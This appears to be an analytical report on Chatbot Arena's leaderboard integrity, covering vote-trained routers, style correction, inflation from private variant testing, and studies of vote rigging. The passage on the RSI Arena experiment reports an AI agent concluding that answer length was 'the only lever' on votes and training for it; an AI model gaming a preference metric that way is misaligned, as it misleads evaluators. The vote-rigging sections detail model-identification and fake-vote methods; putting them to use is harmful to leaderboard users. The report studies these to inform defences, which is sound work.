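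Live votes have shown that a system can gain from knowing which answers suit which prompts. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), a team that included founders of Arena, built a router in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a program that passes each prompt to whichever chatbot is likely to answer it best. They replaced the last layer of a small language model so that, instead of producing text, it gave each of 130 chatbots a Bradley-Terry strength for the prompt it had read. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes so that these strengths predicted the votes as well as possible.

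Four versions of the router entered Arena in January 2025 as ordinary models. They could choose among 34 chatbots. The best router scored 1,389, against 1,364 for the best single chatbot available to it, Google's Gemini-exp-1206. A lead of 25 points implies winning about 54% of battles between the two. The routers wrote no answers themselves, so the whole gain came from sending each prompt to a chatbot that voters tended to prefer for that kind of task, such as OpenAI's o1 for mathematics or Gemini for creative writing.

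The 25 points probably overstate the method's benefit a little, because the top scorer was one of the smaller routers and Frick and colleagues attribute its unusually good result to chance. But all four routers beat Gemini, and the result has held up since. Arena's *Introducing Max* (February 2026) describes a later router, built on more than 5 million votes, that took first place with a score of 1,500.

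The gain also appeared outside Arena. On LiveBench, a test with objectively correct answers, the largest of the 2025 routers scored higher than every chatbot it could choose from. Here arena data raised a score by making the system better, as Arena says happens when providers learn from its users.

A provider that trains its own chatbot cannot send difficult prompts to a competitor, so the router's results don't show how much the same votes would help Google or Cohere. They do give some idea of how the benefit grows with the number of votes. Each doubling of the data brought a smaller improvement in the router's predictions, as Dominguez-Olmedo expected, but the predictions kept improving up to 1.5 million votes, more than four times the 326,000 votes with text in Arena's general public sets.

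### The style that voters like

Voters respond to how an answer looks as well as to what is in it. This could give providers an easy way to gain votes, so Arena corrects for it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how. They add the difference in style between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, almost as if style were another competitor:

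> P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − g·z))

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. The new term z measures how much longer or more formatted A's answer is than B's, and g is the weight voters give this difference. The computer estimates the strengths and the weight together from the votes. A model that wins only because it writes at length gets a lower strength, since the length difference accounts for those wins.

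Four such terms cover length, headers, bold text and lists. Each divides the difference between the two answers by their total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore differ by 20/1,020, or about 2%, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or about 33%.

Length matters more than lists, headers or bold text. In the weights that Arena published in 2024, a length advantage one standard deviation above zero raises an answer's strength by 0.249, or about 43 points, which would turn an even contest into a 56% win rate. The corresponding increases for lists, headers and bold text are between 3 and 5 points. When Li and colleagues applied the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

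The corrected ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025, so training a model simply to write more should now do little to raise its rank there. Other features of style still affect rank. Arena's 2025 study *Sentiment Control* found that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adding tone and emoji to the correction lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 model and raised Claude 3.7's.

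Corrections of this kind can also remove credit that a model deserves. A step-by-step explanation is longer than a bare answer and often better, and votes alone don't show whether people preferred it for its length or its quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and planned randomised trials that would vary an answer's length or formatting while keeping its substance the same.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena compar:IA, found that bold text went with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the analysis included only formatting, but 11.0% higher odds once it also included length and language. Those two factors accounted for nearly half of the apparent effect of bold text.

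The same uncertainty affects the ArenaHard result. AI judges also favor long answers, and *Style Outweighs Substance* found that these judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of alignment. If training on arena data made the copies write longer or neater answers, that alone could have led GPT-4o to favor them.

A small provider does not need private data to learn any of this. Arena has published the weights, and LMArena found them fairly stable up to July 2025. Training on the public sets should therefore fit a model to the general taste of Arena's voters almost as well as training on a private feed would. Private access helps more with tracking changes in what people ask.

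### An experiment with human votes

The second stage of *RSI Arena*, in October 2026, came closest to testing the effect of arena data on human votes. Huang and colleagues gave each of their ten AI agents the records of its own model's 213 to 276 battles. Each record included the questions, both answers and the vote, but not the rival model's name. This is close to what a provider might receive after a private test on Arena. The agents then had three more days to improve their models, and people judged the new versions in a second arena.

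Huang and colleagues compared the two rounds by measuring each model's distance from a fixed opponent, NVIDIA's own trained version of the same base model. After correction for style, eight of the ten models had improved relative to this opponent, and the median gain was 28 points. The models' results on standard benchmarks barely changed, and those that gained most in human preference were not the ones that improved most on benchmarks.

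The largest gain, 172 points, went to a model whose typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Its early answers were often too short to be useful, so the votes reflected a real fault. Another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. One agent, however, concluded from its records that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its model on that basis.

The votes may not have caused these gains, because the agents also had extra time and computing power, and no comparison group had the extra time without the votes. The first round's ratings were also based on only 795 votes among eleven models, or about 145 battles each, so their standard error was roughly 29 points, as large as the median gain. All ten comparisons used the same opponent, NVIDIA's model, so a lucky first round for that model would have made every other model seem to improve afterwards. Eight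 gains out of ten are therefore weaker evidence than eight independent successes.

A better experiment would train several versions of one open-weight model with the same computing power and the same number of examples. A single strong model would write all the training answers, so that no version learned from better ones. The versions would differ only in their data:

| Version | Training data | What it would help to measure |
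|---|---|---|
| 1 | General prompts from outside Arena | The starting point |
| 2 | Outside prompts with Arena's current mix of topics and languages | The value of knowing what people ask about |
| 3 | Prompts from the public 140k set | The value of Arena's older, published data |
| 4 | Arena prompts from the latest month | The value of private, up-to-date access |
| 5 | The same prompts as version 4, with the votes | The value of knowing what people preferred |

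Arena would enter all five versions at the same time, show them equally often and publish every score. Training each version three times would show how much the results vary by chance. With 12,000 votes for each version, the standard error of the difference between two of them would be about 4.5 points, small enough to detect an advantage of around 10. The experiment would take 60,000 votes, or about 0.6% of the votes behind the text leaderboard.

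The same votes could also show how the data helps. If version 4 did better only on prompts that closely matched its training data, it would have memorised them. If its lead disappeared after the correction for style, it would have learned mainly to write in a style voters like. Comparing the five versions on requests collected outside Arena would show whether any of the improvement carried over.

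The comparison between versions 3 and 4 would matter most to the dispute about access. If they scored about the same, the data already published would give a newcomer most of what the large providers have. If version 4 were well ahead, last year's conversations would not be enough, and Arena would have to publish new ones regularly to make the contest fair.

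## Does private testing inflate published scores?

A provider can raise its published score without training on any of the data by privately testing several variants and publishing the best scorer. Part of the gain from this best-of-N selection is luck. A provider that tests dozens of variants can expect to gain 10 to 25 points from luck, but this advantage fades as more votes come in. The rest of the gain, which can be much larger, reflects real differences between the variants and persists. Singh and colleagues counted both parts as inflation, while Arena counted only the luck, which is largely why their estimates are so far apart.

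### The luck in a best score

A measured score can land above or below a model's true strength. If a provider tests one variant, the error is as likely to help as to hurt. If it tests several and keeps the highest score, it tends to keep a variant whose error was upward. For N variants of equal strength,

> E[max(X₁, …, X_N)] > E[X₁]

Here each X is one variant's measured score, and E is the average over many repetitions. Singh and colleagues prove that this holds for two or more variants whenever the scores contain some random error. The highest score is never below the first and is sometimes above it, so its average must be higher.

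Identical variants show the size of the effect, because any difference between their scores must be luck. Suppose a provider submits 50 copies of one model and each gets 3,000 votes. The standard error of each score is about 6.3 points. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard errors above the centre, so the winning copy's score will be about 14 points too high. The same calculation gives the expected luck for other cases:

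| Identical variants tested | Standard errors above the true score | Points, at 1,000 votes each | Points, at 3,000 votes each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Most of the gain from luck comes from the first few variants. At 3,000 votes each, picking the best of ten identical copies adds about 10 points to the score, and testing forty more adds only another 4 or 5.

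Singh and colleagues give a higher figure, 17.7 points, for 50 identical variants. They multiply the standard error by √(2 ln N), a common approximation that is too high unless N, the number of variants, is extremely large. LMArena ran a simulation starting from real Arena data and got a lower figure, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Ties may explain why LMArena's figure is lower, because a tie moves a score less than a win or a loss does. If a third of the votes were ties, the standard error would fall to about 5.2 points and the expected gain from luck to about 12.

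The two sides nearly agree on this part of the question. LMArena called the effect minimal, but its estimate of 11 points is larger than the seven-point gap between first and second place in November 2026. The estimate also assumes more votes than Arena required. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the audit's simulation, states that a model has at least 3,000 battles, but the threshold for privately tested models was 2,000 votes at the time and is now 1,000. The effect of luck is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of votes, so Arena's 11 points would become about 13 at 2,000 votes and 19 at 1,000.

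### How fresh votes wear the luck away

Arena keeps collecting votes on a model after its release. By then the provider has made its choice, so the errors in the new votes are as likely to lower the score as to raise it. If Arena adds these votes to the old ones, the luck is diluted:

> remaining luck = original luck × old votes / (old votes + fresh votes)

After 3,000 votes, the winner of the 50 copies scores 14 points too high. Adding 3,000 new votes reduces the error to about 7 points, and adding 27,000 reduces it to about 1.4. If Arena discards the private votes and scores the model only on votes cast after its release, the expected error is zero from the start, although the margin of error will be wide at first.

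LMArena wrote that the selection bias "quickly goes to zero". It does approach zero, but if Arena keeps the old votes, a model needs nine times as many new votes as old ones to remove 90% of the bias. The delay matters because providers publicize Arena scores at launch, before new votes have removed the extra points.

### Variants that voters really prefer

Developers rarely test identical copies of a model. Singh and colleagues point out that they usually end up with several candidates, trained with different data or settings, that are about equally good overall but strong at different tasks. If voters really prefer one of these candidates, it should keep most of its lead as Arena collects more votes.

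The two effects can be separated with a little algebra. Let T be the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, meaning how much they really differ, and s the standard error of each measurement. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(T² + s²), and on average a share s²/(T² + s²) of the winner's lead is luck. For 20 variants with 3,000 votes each, this gives:

| True spread between variants (T) | Winner's measured lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
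|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 points | 11.8 | 0 | 11.8 |
| 10 points | 22.1 | 15.8 | 6.3 |
| 20 points | 39.2 | 35.6 | 3.6 |
| 26 points | 50.0 | 47.2 | 2.8 |

As the variants become more different, the total gain rises and the luck falls. A clearly better variant doesn't need luck to win.

The spread therefore determines the result of the audit's best-known simulation, and Singh and colleagues had to assume a value for it. Their May 2025 preprint also reports that result inconsistently. In a summary box, they report that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text and appendix, they report that 20 variants raise it by about 50. These figures cannot describe the same simulation, because a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a spread of about 26 points, and with that spread 10 variants would gain only 41. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would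 need a spread of about 65.

The box probably describes an earlier version of the figure. *Feedback on Figure 7* criticises a plot with a 100-point gain, which it says came from drawing random numbers around 1,200 without simulating any battles. In the May text, Singh and colleagues say they generated battles and estimated the scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The 50-point gain is therefore the one to use, but it still depends on the spread, which neither the figure's caption nor the appendix gives. The appendix includes an example with a spread of 20 points and 50 variants, and calculates a gain of 56 points. The exact average for that case is about 47.

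Arena objected that the simulation mixed real differences with luck. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping a provider find its best model is "part of a benchmark's job". That is right for the released model. If voters prefer it by 40 points, its score should be 40 points higher, however the provider found it. But Arena's own simulation used only identical variants, so it couldn't measure the effect of choosing a better model, and its estimate of 11 points does not show that private testing changes published scores by only that much.

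This kind of selection can still mislead readers who use the leaderboard to compare companies. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, A and B, in which B was better on average. A's provider tested several variants and published the best, while B's provider submitted only one, and A finished higher. A's published model may really have been better than B's, but B's provider might have had an even better one among the candidates it never tested. A reader who concluded that A's provider was better at building models would be wrong.

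A variant can also win votes for reasons that matter little outside the arena, such as length or a cheerful tone. Collecting more votes from the same community will not reveal this, because its voters reward the same things.

### How many variants providers tested

Singh and colleagues looked for private variants in the battles their script collected between January and March 2025. On the main text arena they attributed 27 to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. Smaller companies such as Reka had one. Cohere had four on the text arena, all submitted for the audit, and Singh and colleagues say it had never tested privately before.

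Asking a model who made it, as the script did, is often enough to identify its developer. The variant called kronus gave 73 answers naming Meta, and enigma gave 220 naming Google. But a model can repeat false claims about its origins from its training data. Arena's own routers, which pass prompts to other companies' chatbots, answered that they were ChatGPT or a Google model, and Singh and colleagues had to reassign them by hand. They could not match another 14 private models to any developer.

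Llama variants are harder to attribute to a company than most, because anyone can download Llama's weights and train it further, and another company's version might still answer that it was Llama. The evidence is weakest for seven variants named unicorn-engine, which gave only 18 identifying answers between them. The examples in the audit name Llama without saying who trained the model. Excluding these seven would reduce Meta's count to 20, still twice Google's.

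The count may also be too low, since the script captured only a small sample of battles. LMArena did not dispute the 27 in its reply, and *Feedback on Figure 7* itself assumes that the number of variants is "at most 50". The number is probably about right. The preprint also says that Meta tested all 27 in March, but this is doubtful because its own tables show at least two of them in battles in February.

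Some of the 27 variants the script found may have been candidates for different models in the Llama 4 family, or early versions that Meta had already replaced. Best-of-27 is therefore an upper limit on the selection behind any one published score, at least among those variants.

Singh and colleagues suspect that private testing began before the period their data covers. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of ChatGPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another experimental Gemini model took the lead on the 21st. They argue that a company is unlikely to produce two new leaders in a week unless it is testing several variants at once. This is plausible, but the dates aren't enough to tell how many variants Google was testing.

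### Two tests with Aya Vision

Singh and colleagues could not see the secret scores of other companies' variants, so they ran tests with Cohere's own models. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small model that can read images, without telling Arena that they were the same. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both finalists for release.

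| Submission | Arena score | Margin of error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aya Vision 8B, one copy | 1,052 | ±21/22 |
| Aya Vision 8B, identical copy | 1,069 | ±19/23 |
| Aya Vision 32B, one version | 1,059 | ±18/23 |
| Aya Vision 32B, different version | 1,097 | ±29/25 |

Four other models ranked between the identical copies. LMArena correctly replied that the intervals overlap, so the two scores are consistent with equal quality. The standard error of the gap is about 15 points, so two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart in roughly a quarter of such tests. (LMArena's reply gave the lower score as 1,054 and slightly different margins.)

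The result is still a problem despite the overlap, because leaderboards rank models even when their scores are statistically indistinguishable. A provider allowed to choose would publish 1,069, gaining 17 points over the other copy, or 8.5 over the average of the two, without improving the model. The margins suggest about 1,000 votes for each copy. The expected gain from two copies at that number is 6 points, so the 8.5-point gain is roughly in line with theory.

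Nine models ranked between the two versions of Aya Vision 32B. The two versions' intervals overlap, but the 38-point gap between their scores is about 2.2 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version. However, Singh and colleagues describe the scores as the "extreme ends" of those the two models obtained, so selection may explain part of the gap. A single pair of versions also cannot establish the typical spread between variants. Arena could calculate that spread from the hundreds of private tests it has run and publish it without naming any provider.

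### Llama 4 Maverick

The most famous case of private testing involved a further problem, because the model Arena ranked was not the one Meta released. Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025. In an announcement that Willison reproduces, Ahmed Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, cited a score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. According to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, that score put the model second, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of GPT-4o. Researchers then found a note in Meta's documents that the tested version differed from the public one.

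Arena said, in a response quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said that Meta's reading of Arena's policy did not match what Arena expected from providers. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for people to inspect, promised stricter rules and added the public version of Maverick to the arena.

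*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), from The Decoder, reported that the public version of Maverick ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder added that score differences between models were often marginal, so a fall of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality. Still, people who downloaded Maverick because of its second place got a model that voters liked less.

Luck probably had little to do with the fall. Picking the highest scorer of 27 equally good variants would have added about 13 points at 3,000 votes, and fresh votes on the experimental version would have removed that gain. But more votes on the experimental version could not have corrected the score of a different model. Voters may have liked the experimental version partly for its tone and emoji, since Arena later found that correcting for both lowered the rank of an experimental Llama 4 model.

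The released battles let outsiders read the winning answers and judge whether they deserved to win. The battles could not show how much selection had contributed to the published score, because that would have required the scores of the other variants. Singh and colleagues report in their conference abstract that one provider tested 27 variants before publishing a model that ranked second.

### What the present rules correct

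Arena has changed its rules twice in response to these problems. In its reply to the audit, LMArena promised to label a model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. A provider could therefore have tested 10 variants with 2,000 votes each, gained an expected 12 points from luck, and avoided the label.

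The current policy covers more cases. Arena now marks the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes". It no longer says how many are enough, and it doesn't say whether they replace the private votes or are added to them. Suppose a provider publishes the best of 27 equally good variants after 1,000 votes each, so that its score is 22 points too high. If Arena removes the label after 2,000 fresh votes, the score will still be about 7 points too high if the old votes are kept, but the expected error will be zero if they are dropped.

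Careful readers will see the label and wait, but it does not lower the score, so a company can still announce that it has reached first place.

Arena also does not let a provider withdraw a public model once testing has started, and it will publish the score whatever it is. Otherwise, a provider could still select which scores appear after release by withdrawing any model that did badly. Providers may still withdraw private variants.

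Arena's rules for models it lists shortly before their official release reflect the lesson of Llama 4. The provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and must make the model available to the public within two weeks. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest the model. These rules address the Maverick problem directly, although Arena does not explain in the policy how it would discover a difference. Outsiders can check an open-weight model by running it and comparing its answers with published battles, but this is much harder when the model stays on its provider's servers.

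Arena has also dropped a sentence that could have allowed smaller differences. In the version of 30 April 2026, Arena said that a provider "may choose a system prompt" for a public model. A system prompt is standing instructions that the user does not see, and it can make the same model more cheerful or thorough. The October text no longer offers this choice but does not forbid it.

None of these rules limits selection among variants that really differ. A provider may still test as many of these variants as Arena's system can handle, and only the provider sees the results.

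### Copies on the public leaderboard

A provider can also publicly list several near-identical models and advertise whichever ranks highest. Preliminary labels don't prevent this, because every vote may come after release. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a provider with a realistic but uncertain chance of first place gains from adding a copy if there are enough models and votes. For example, if ten providers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies instead, its chance rises to 10/19, or 53%.

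Hays and colleagues estimated the practical effect by simulating new votes, treating the scores in Arena's largest rankings on 1 January 2026 as the true ones. A single extra copy raised some models by seven or more places. The gains were largest in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer, and for models whose scores were close to those of many others. The simulation assumes that Arena would accept all the copies and keep them in battles, which it might not.

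Their remedy is called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each provider ranks its own models in advance, and Arena then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models ranked above it. For example, if Cohere had ranked the Aya copy that scored 1,069 above the identical copy that scored 1,052, both scores would have stood. If it had ranked them the other way round, both copies would have received 1,052. Cohere could not have known which copy would be luckier, so its best score would have averaged 1,060.5, the same as if it had submitted only one.

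But a provider that ranks its own models wrongly can lower a good model's place on the leaderboard. It may also have a reason to rank them dishonestly. A company with little chance of winning overall might put its open-weight model first to protect its position among open-weight models, even if the company's closed model is better. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest applying the correction separately within each leaderboard, or only to models whose intervals overlap. They also recommend private testing so that providers can learn how to rank their own models. They note that providers can't benefit from lucky results in these tests as long as Arena excludes the private votes from the public ranking.

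Adding a competitor has little effect on other models' scores in calculations that assume all votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but real votes don't follow it exactly. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment that added ten copies of whichever model would most help a chosen competitor. One model rose from 19th place to 4th, although others with similar ranks moved much less. Even without copies, including or excluding one family of models could shift another model by up to four places.

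Arena does not specify in its policy whether battles involving private variants count towards the scores of the public models they meet. If they do, a provider that enters many variants could change its rivals' ranks as well as its own. Leaving those battles out of the public ranking would prevent this.

### How large a lead has to be

Readers could allow for selection if they knew how many variants a provider had tested. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many variants a provider could have tested privately before a published lead stops being good evidence. The paper's formula can be applied to an arena. Suppose a new model and an established rival have 3,000 votes each, and all of the new model's votes come from its private test. If the provider tested only one variant, a lead of about 15 points is significant at the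 usual 5% level. If it chose the best of 27, the lead has to be about 24 points to show that at least one of its variants is better than the rival.

Yang and Chen mainly studied fixed question sets, where similarity between variants offers some protection against inflated scores. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so their scores rise and fall together, and testing 27 of them may require no more correction than testing between 5 and 19 unrelated models. Identical copies would get identical scores, so a developer would gain nothing by testing several. An arena offers much less of this protection because each copy gets different prompts and voters, which is how two copies of Aya Vision came to score 17 points apart.

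Small leads can be unconvincing for reasons other than hidden selection. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used fixed tests, and found that 391 of the leads were too small to be convincing even assuming no selection.

They recommend that a leaderboard publish the number of candidates and a record showing that the provider fixed the list before seeing any results. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) also argues for registering variants in advance. It proposes a statistical test of how many forged votes a ranking can tolerate, and calculates that under one setting, choosing among 27 variants uses up as much of that tolerance as 35 forged votes.

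Yang and Chen also suggest confirming the result with separate data, which would let Arena publish an unbiased score on launch day. Arena could show the provider the results from half of each variant's private votes, let it choose a variant, and publish that variant's score from the other half. With 3,000 votes per variant, the margin of error would widen from about 12 points to 18, but the provider could no longer choose a lucky score.

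Limiting the number of variants would also reduce the real part of the gain. If variants have a true spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 leads the average by about 42 points and the best of three by about 18. The limit would have to apply to a whole launch, as Singh and colleagues propose in one passage. They also suggest a maximum of three variants at a time, but a provider could still test 27 in nine rounds.

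## Does publishing the data help vote manipulation?

Someone who wants a model to rank higher can also cheat by voting for it regardless of what it answers. To do this, they have to work out which of two unnamed answers came from that model. One objection to publishing conversations is that thousands of answers labelled with model names would make this easier. An argument for publishing is that people outside Arena need the raw records to detect fraudulent votes or check how Arena removes them. Studies of vote rigging suggest that published conversations help a cheat very little, because anyone can get similar answers from the models themselves. Published votes may help slightly more.

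Gamblers, as well as providers, have a motive to manipulate votes. According to DeFi Rate, the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket will use Arena's text leaderboard, without the style correction, to settle bets on 31 December 2026. Kalshi will check it at 10 a.m. New York time and Polymarket at noon, so a gambler needs the chosen model to lead only when the market checks.

### Recognising an anonymous model

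In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested how anonymous the answers are. Their co-authors included Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive. In August 2024, five months before publishing, they told Arena about the weakness they had found. Arena said at the time of publication that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

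The researchers collected 50 answers to each question from each of 22 models, then trained simple programs to tell one model's answers from the rest by their wording. With the most revealing questions, the programs were right more than 95% of the time for most models. Building them cost about $440. Some of the questions came from *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, but questions from unrelated public collections worked about as well. The researchers got all the answers directly from the models.

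Later work also relied on identifying the model behind an anonymous answer. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a program to do this for any answer, and Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, built a stronger program that recognises one model at a time. *Leaderboard Hacking* describes methods that compare an anonymous answer with what each candidate model would have written.

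| Study | The program's task | How often it was right | What published arena data was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | Decide whether one model wrote an answer | Over 95% for most models | Some questions, simulated rankings, tests of defences |
| Min and colleagues | Name one of 25 models | About 79% | Simulated rankings, choosing votes |
| Cho and Kim | Pick one model's answer out of two | 89% to 100% | Questions in one of two tests, simulated rankings |
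| *Leaderboard Hacking* | Name the model that wrote an answer | Over 80% for open-weight models, roughly 40–50% for others | Answers to identify, simulated rankings, choosing prompts |

The accuracy figures are not comparable, because random guessing is right half the time with two answers and 4% of the time with 25 models. Min and colleagues also tested their program on answers from Arena. They had trained it only on answers they generated themselves, but it correctly identified 161 of 180 Arena answers to questions that were not in its training data.

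Cho and Kim's results give a rough idea of how much published prompts help a cheat. Their recognisers averaged 95% accuracy on prompts from Arena's public data and 94% on prompts from Alpaca, an unrelated public collection. Since a cheat chooses which prompts to use, a recogniser that works on Alpaca prompts is good enough.

Even a much better recogniser only partly reduces the number of prompts needed to manipulate the rankings. In Cho and Kim's simulation, moving a model from fifth place to first took 22,200 prompts with their recogniser and 26,400 with one that used only answer length. The difference was larger for a model in 45th place, which needed 64,700 prompts instead of 109,100.

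A cheat can also collect labelled answers on Arena, which shows the models' names after each vote. These answers are more recent than any public dataset. A provider promoting its own model finds this even easier, because the answers come from its own servers. Publishing fresh conversations would save an outsider some of the $440.

### How many votes a rank costs

Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested how much recognising a model helps an attacker by adding fake votes to about 1.7 million votes that Arena had published and recalculating the ranking. Their simulated attacker voted only when the program recognised the target model, and the program was wrong 5% of the time.

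Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Casting those votes took 206,000 prompts, because the site has so many models that the target appeared in only about one battle in 65. The researchers write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results include exceptions. Moving GPT-4o from third place to fourth took 3,125 votes, probably because it had almost four times as many genuine votes as the models on either side of it. Near the bottom, where models have few votes, 381 were enough to move a model up four places.

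An attacker can raise a target model's rank without waiting for it to appear in a battle. If the target is just below model B, a vote for some third model against B lowers B's score, and the target may then pass it. Min and colleagues simulated attackers who voted on every battle in this way. With 20,000 extra votes and the models' names always known, these attackers raised their models by about ten places on average, compared with about four for attackers who concentrated on the target's own battles.

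*Leaderboard Hacking* reports that the number of fake votes an attacker needs rises roughly in proportion to the number of real ones. Arena's text leaderboard now has 5.4 times as many votes as Huang, Nasr and colleagues used. If the gaps between models were the same, moving a model from fifth to first would now take about 17,000 fake votes and more than a million prompts.

A new model is much easier to move. If it has won half of its 3,000 battles against opponents of equal strength, 100 extra wins raise its score by

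> 173.7 × ln(1,600 / 1,500) ≈ 11 points

When a model has few battles, 100 manipulated votes would raise its score by more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026. After 30,000 battles, the same votes would add about one point. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are also vulnerable because their models have fewer battles.

### What the published votes add

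Only Min and colleagues compared attackers who had the voting history with attackers who had only the public scores. With the history, an attacker can recalculate the whole ranking for each possible vote and choose the vote that helps most, rather than having to estimate each vote's effect from the scores.

In their most realistic simulation, with 25 models, about 23,000 votes and an imperfect recogniser, an attacker using the vote history raised four target models by an average of five places, compared with three using the scores alone. This is the best evidence that secrecy would help. It also counts against the view that votes are safe to publish without text, because the history contained none.

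The advantage disappeared on the full leaderboard of 129 models. The two kinds of attacker did about equally well when they knew the models' names. When they could identify the models in only half the battles, attackers with just the scores gained six places, while the others gained four. So withholding votes might slow an attacker on a small leaderboard, but it would not stop one, and Arena can't withhold the scores without giving up the leaderboard.

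*Leaderboard Hacking* describes another kind of manipulation, which doesn't require the attacker to recognise the models. The attacker asks only questions that the favoured model handles unusually well, then votes honestly. In simulations on the 100k set, adding at most 10,000 battles of this kind moved some models up by as many as 15 places. The published data showed which language suited each model best, but Arena's category rankings contain similar information.

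The simulated gain of 15 places is probably an overestimate. The simulation added copies of real battles in each model's best language, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. With about 40 languages to choose from, a model's best one may be where it got lucky, and copying those battles thousands of times amplifies the effect of that luck. The model might do worse on new prompts in the same language. The method could still work for a model that really is better at a particular language, such as Hungarian.

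All these studies used Arena's published votes to measure how far a rank could move. If Arena had published nothing, the weakness would still have existed, but outside researchers would have found it much harder to measure.

### Which defences worked

Huang, Nasr and colleagues break the price of an attack into three parts:

> cost = number of accounts × price of an account + number of prompts × price of a prompt + cost of the recogniser

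The recogniser is cheap, so a defender has to raise the cost of accounts and prompts. If each account could send only 100 prompts, an attacker who needed 206,000 would have to open 2,060 accounts. Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, and a test that separates people from programs does the same for each prompt.

The researchers also suggest discounting prompts that users have sent before. Each of their programs worked on only one prompt, so an attacker would need a new program for every prompt, at about $2.20 each, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. But the programs built by Min and colleagues and by Cho and Kim also recognised models from answers to unfamiliar questions, so a better-equipped attacker would avoid most of this cost.

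Another defence looks for voters whose choices are unlike everyone else's. Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculate

> T = −2 ln(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

Here each p is the probability that an ordinary voter would have made the same choice, so a large T means an unusual voting record. The defender compares T with the values for simulated honest voters and flags anyone in the most extreme 1%. This caught attackers who voted at random in battles that did not involve their target, but not those who followed the public ranking in such battles, because their votes looked normal.

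The attackers could therefore use the leaderboard to hide. The researchers tried publishing slightly wrong scores, so that anyone copying them would stand out. Larger errors in the scores exposed more attackers but also put more models in the wrong order, which is a serious drawback when the leading models' scores are so close.

Min and colleagues tested three defences, and none was enough. Suspending people who kept giving the same response removed 80% of the gain from the crudest attack, in which the attacker skips every battle that doesn't include the target model. A statistical test caught some of the other attacks, but attackers who mixed in ordinary votes mostly escaped it. The method that used only public scores was hard to detect even without ordinary votes mixed in.

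Their third defence discarded surprising results. At its strictest setting, it ignored wins by any model that had less than a 30% chance of winning, which cut the attackers' gain from about ten places to six or seven. The filter would also distort a ranking that nobody had manipulated. If model A beats model B three times in four, the filter discards all of B's wins, so A appears to beat B every time.

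Huang, Nasr and colleagues report that by January 2025 Arena had bot protection, limits on voting speed and a way to detect malicious users, and was adding logins and another bot test. In its mid-2025 policy, LMArena named attacks with many fake identities as a concern and said it planned more statistical checks and optional logins. Arena's April 2026 policy has no section on vote security, though the company excludes statistically abnormal voters. It also tells users in its FAQ that they may vote as often as they like, which is hard to reconcile with a strict limit on each account.

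### Careless votes and cleaned data

Many bad votes are probably careless rather than dishonest. People who choose at random make the ranking less precise but don't favour any particular model. If two models are 100 points apart, the stronger wins 64% of the time. If a fifth of voters choose at random, its win rate falls to about 61% and the gap appears to be 79 points. The order stays the same, but Arena needs about 1.6 times as many votes to measure the smaller gap with the same confidence.

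Uninformed votes are worse, because they can all lean the same way. If voters miss factual errors in confident answers, collecting more votes won't correct the mistake. The best check is still the blind re-grading by graduate students in Arena's founding paper. Nobody outside Arena seems to have repeated it with human judges on a large sample of the newer public battles. Doing so would be worthwhile, but would require access to the conversations.

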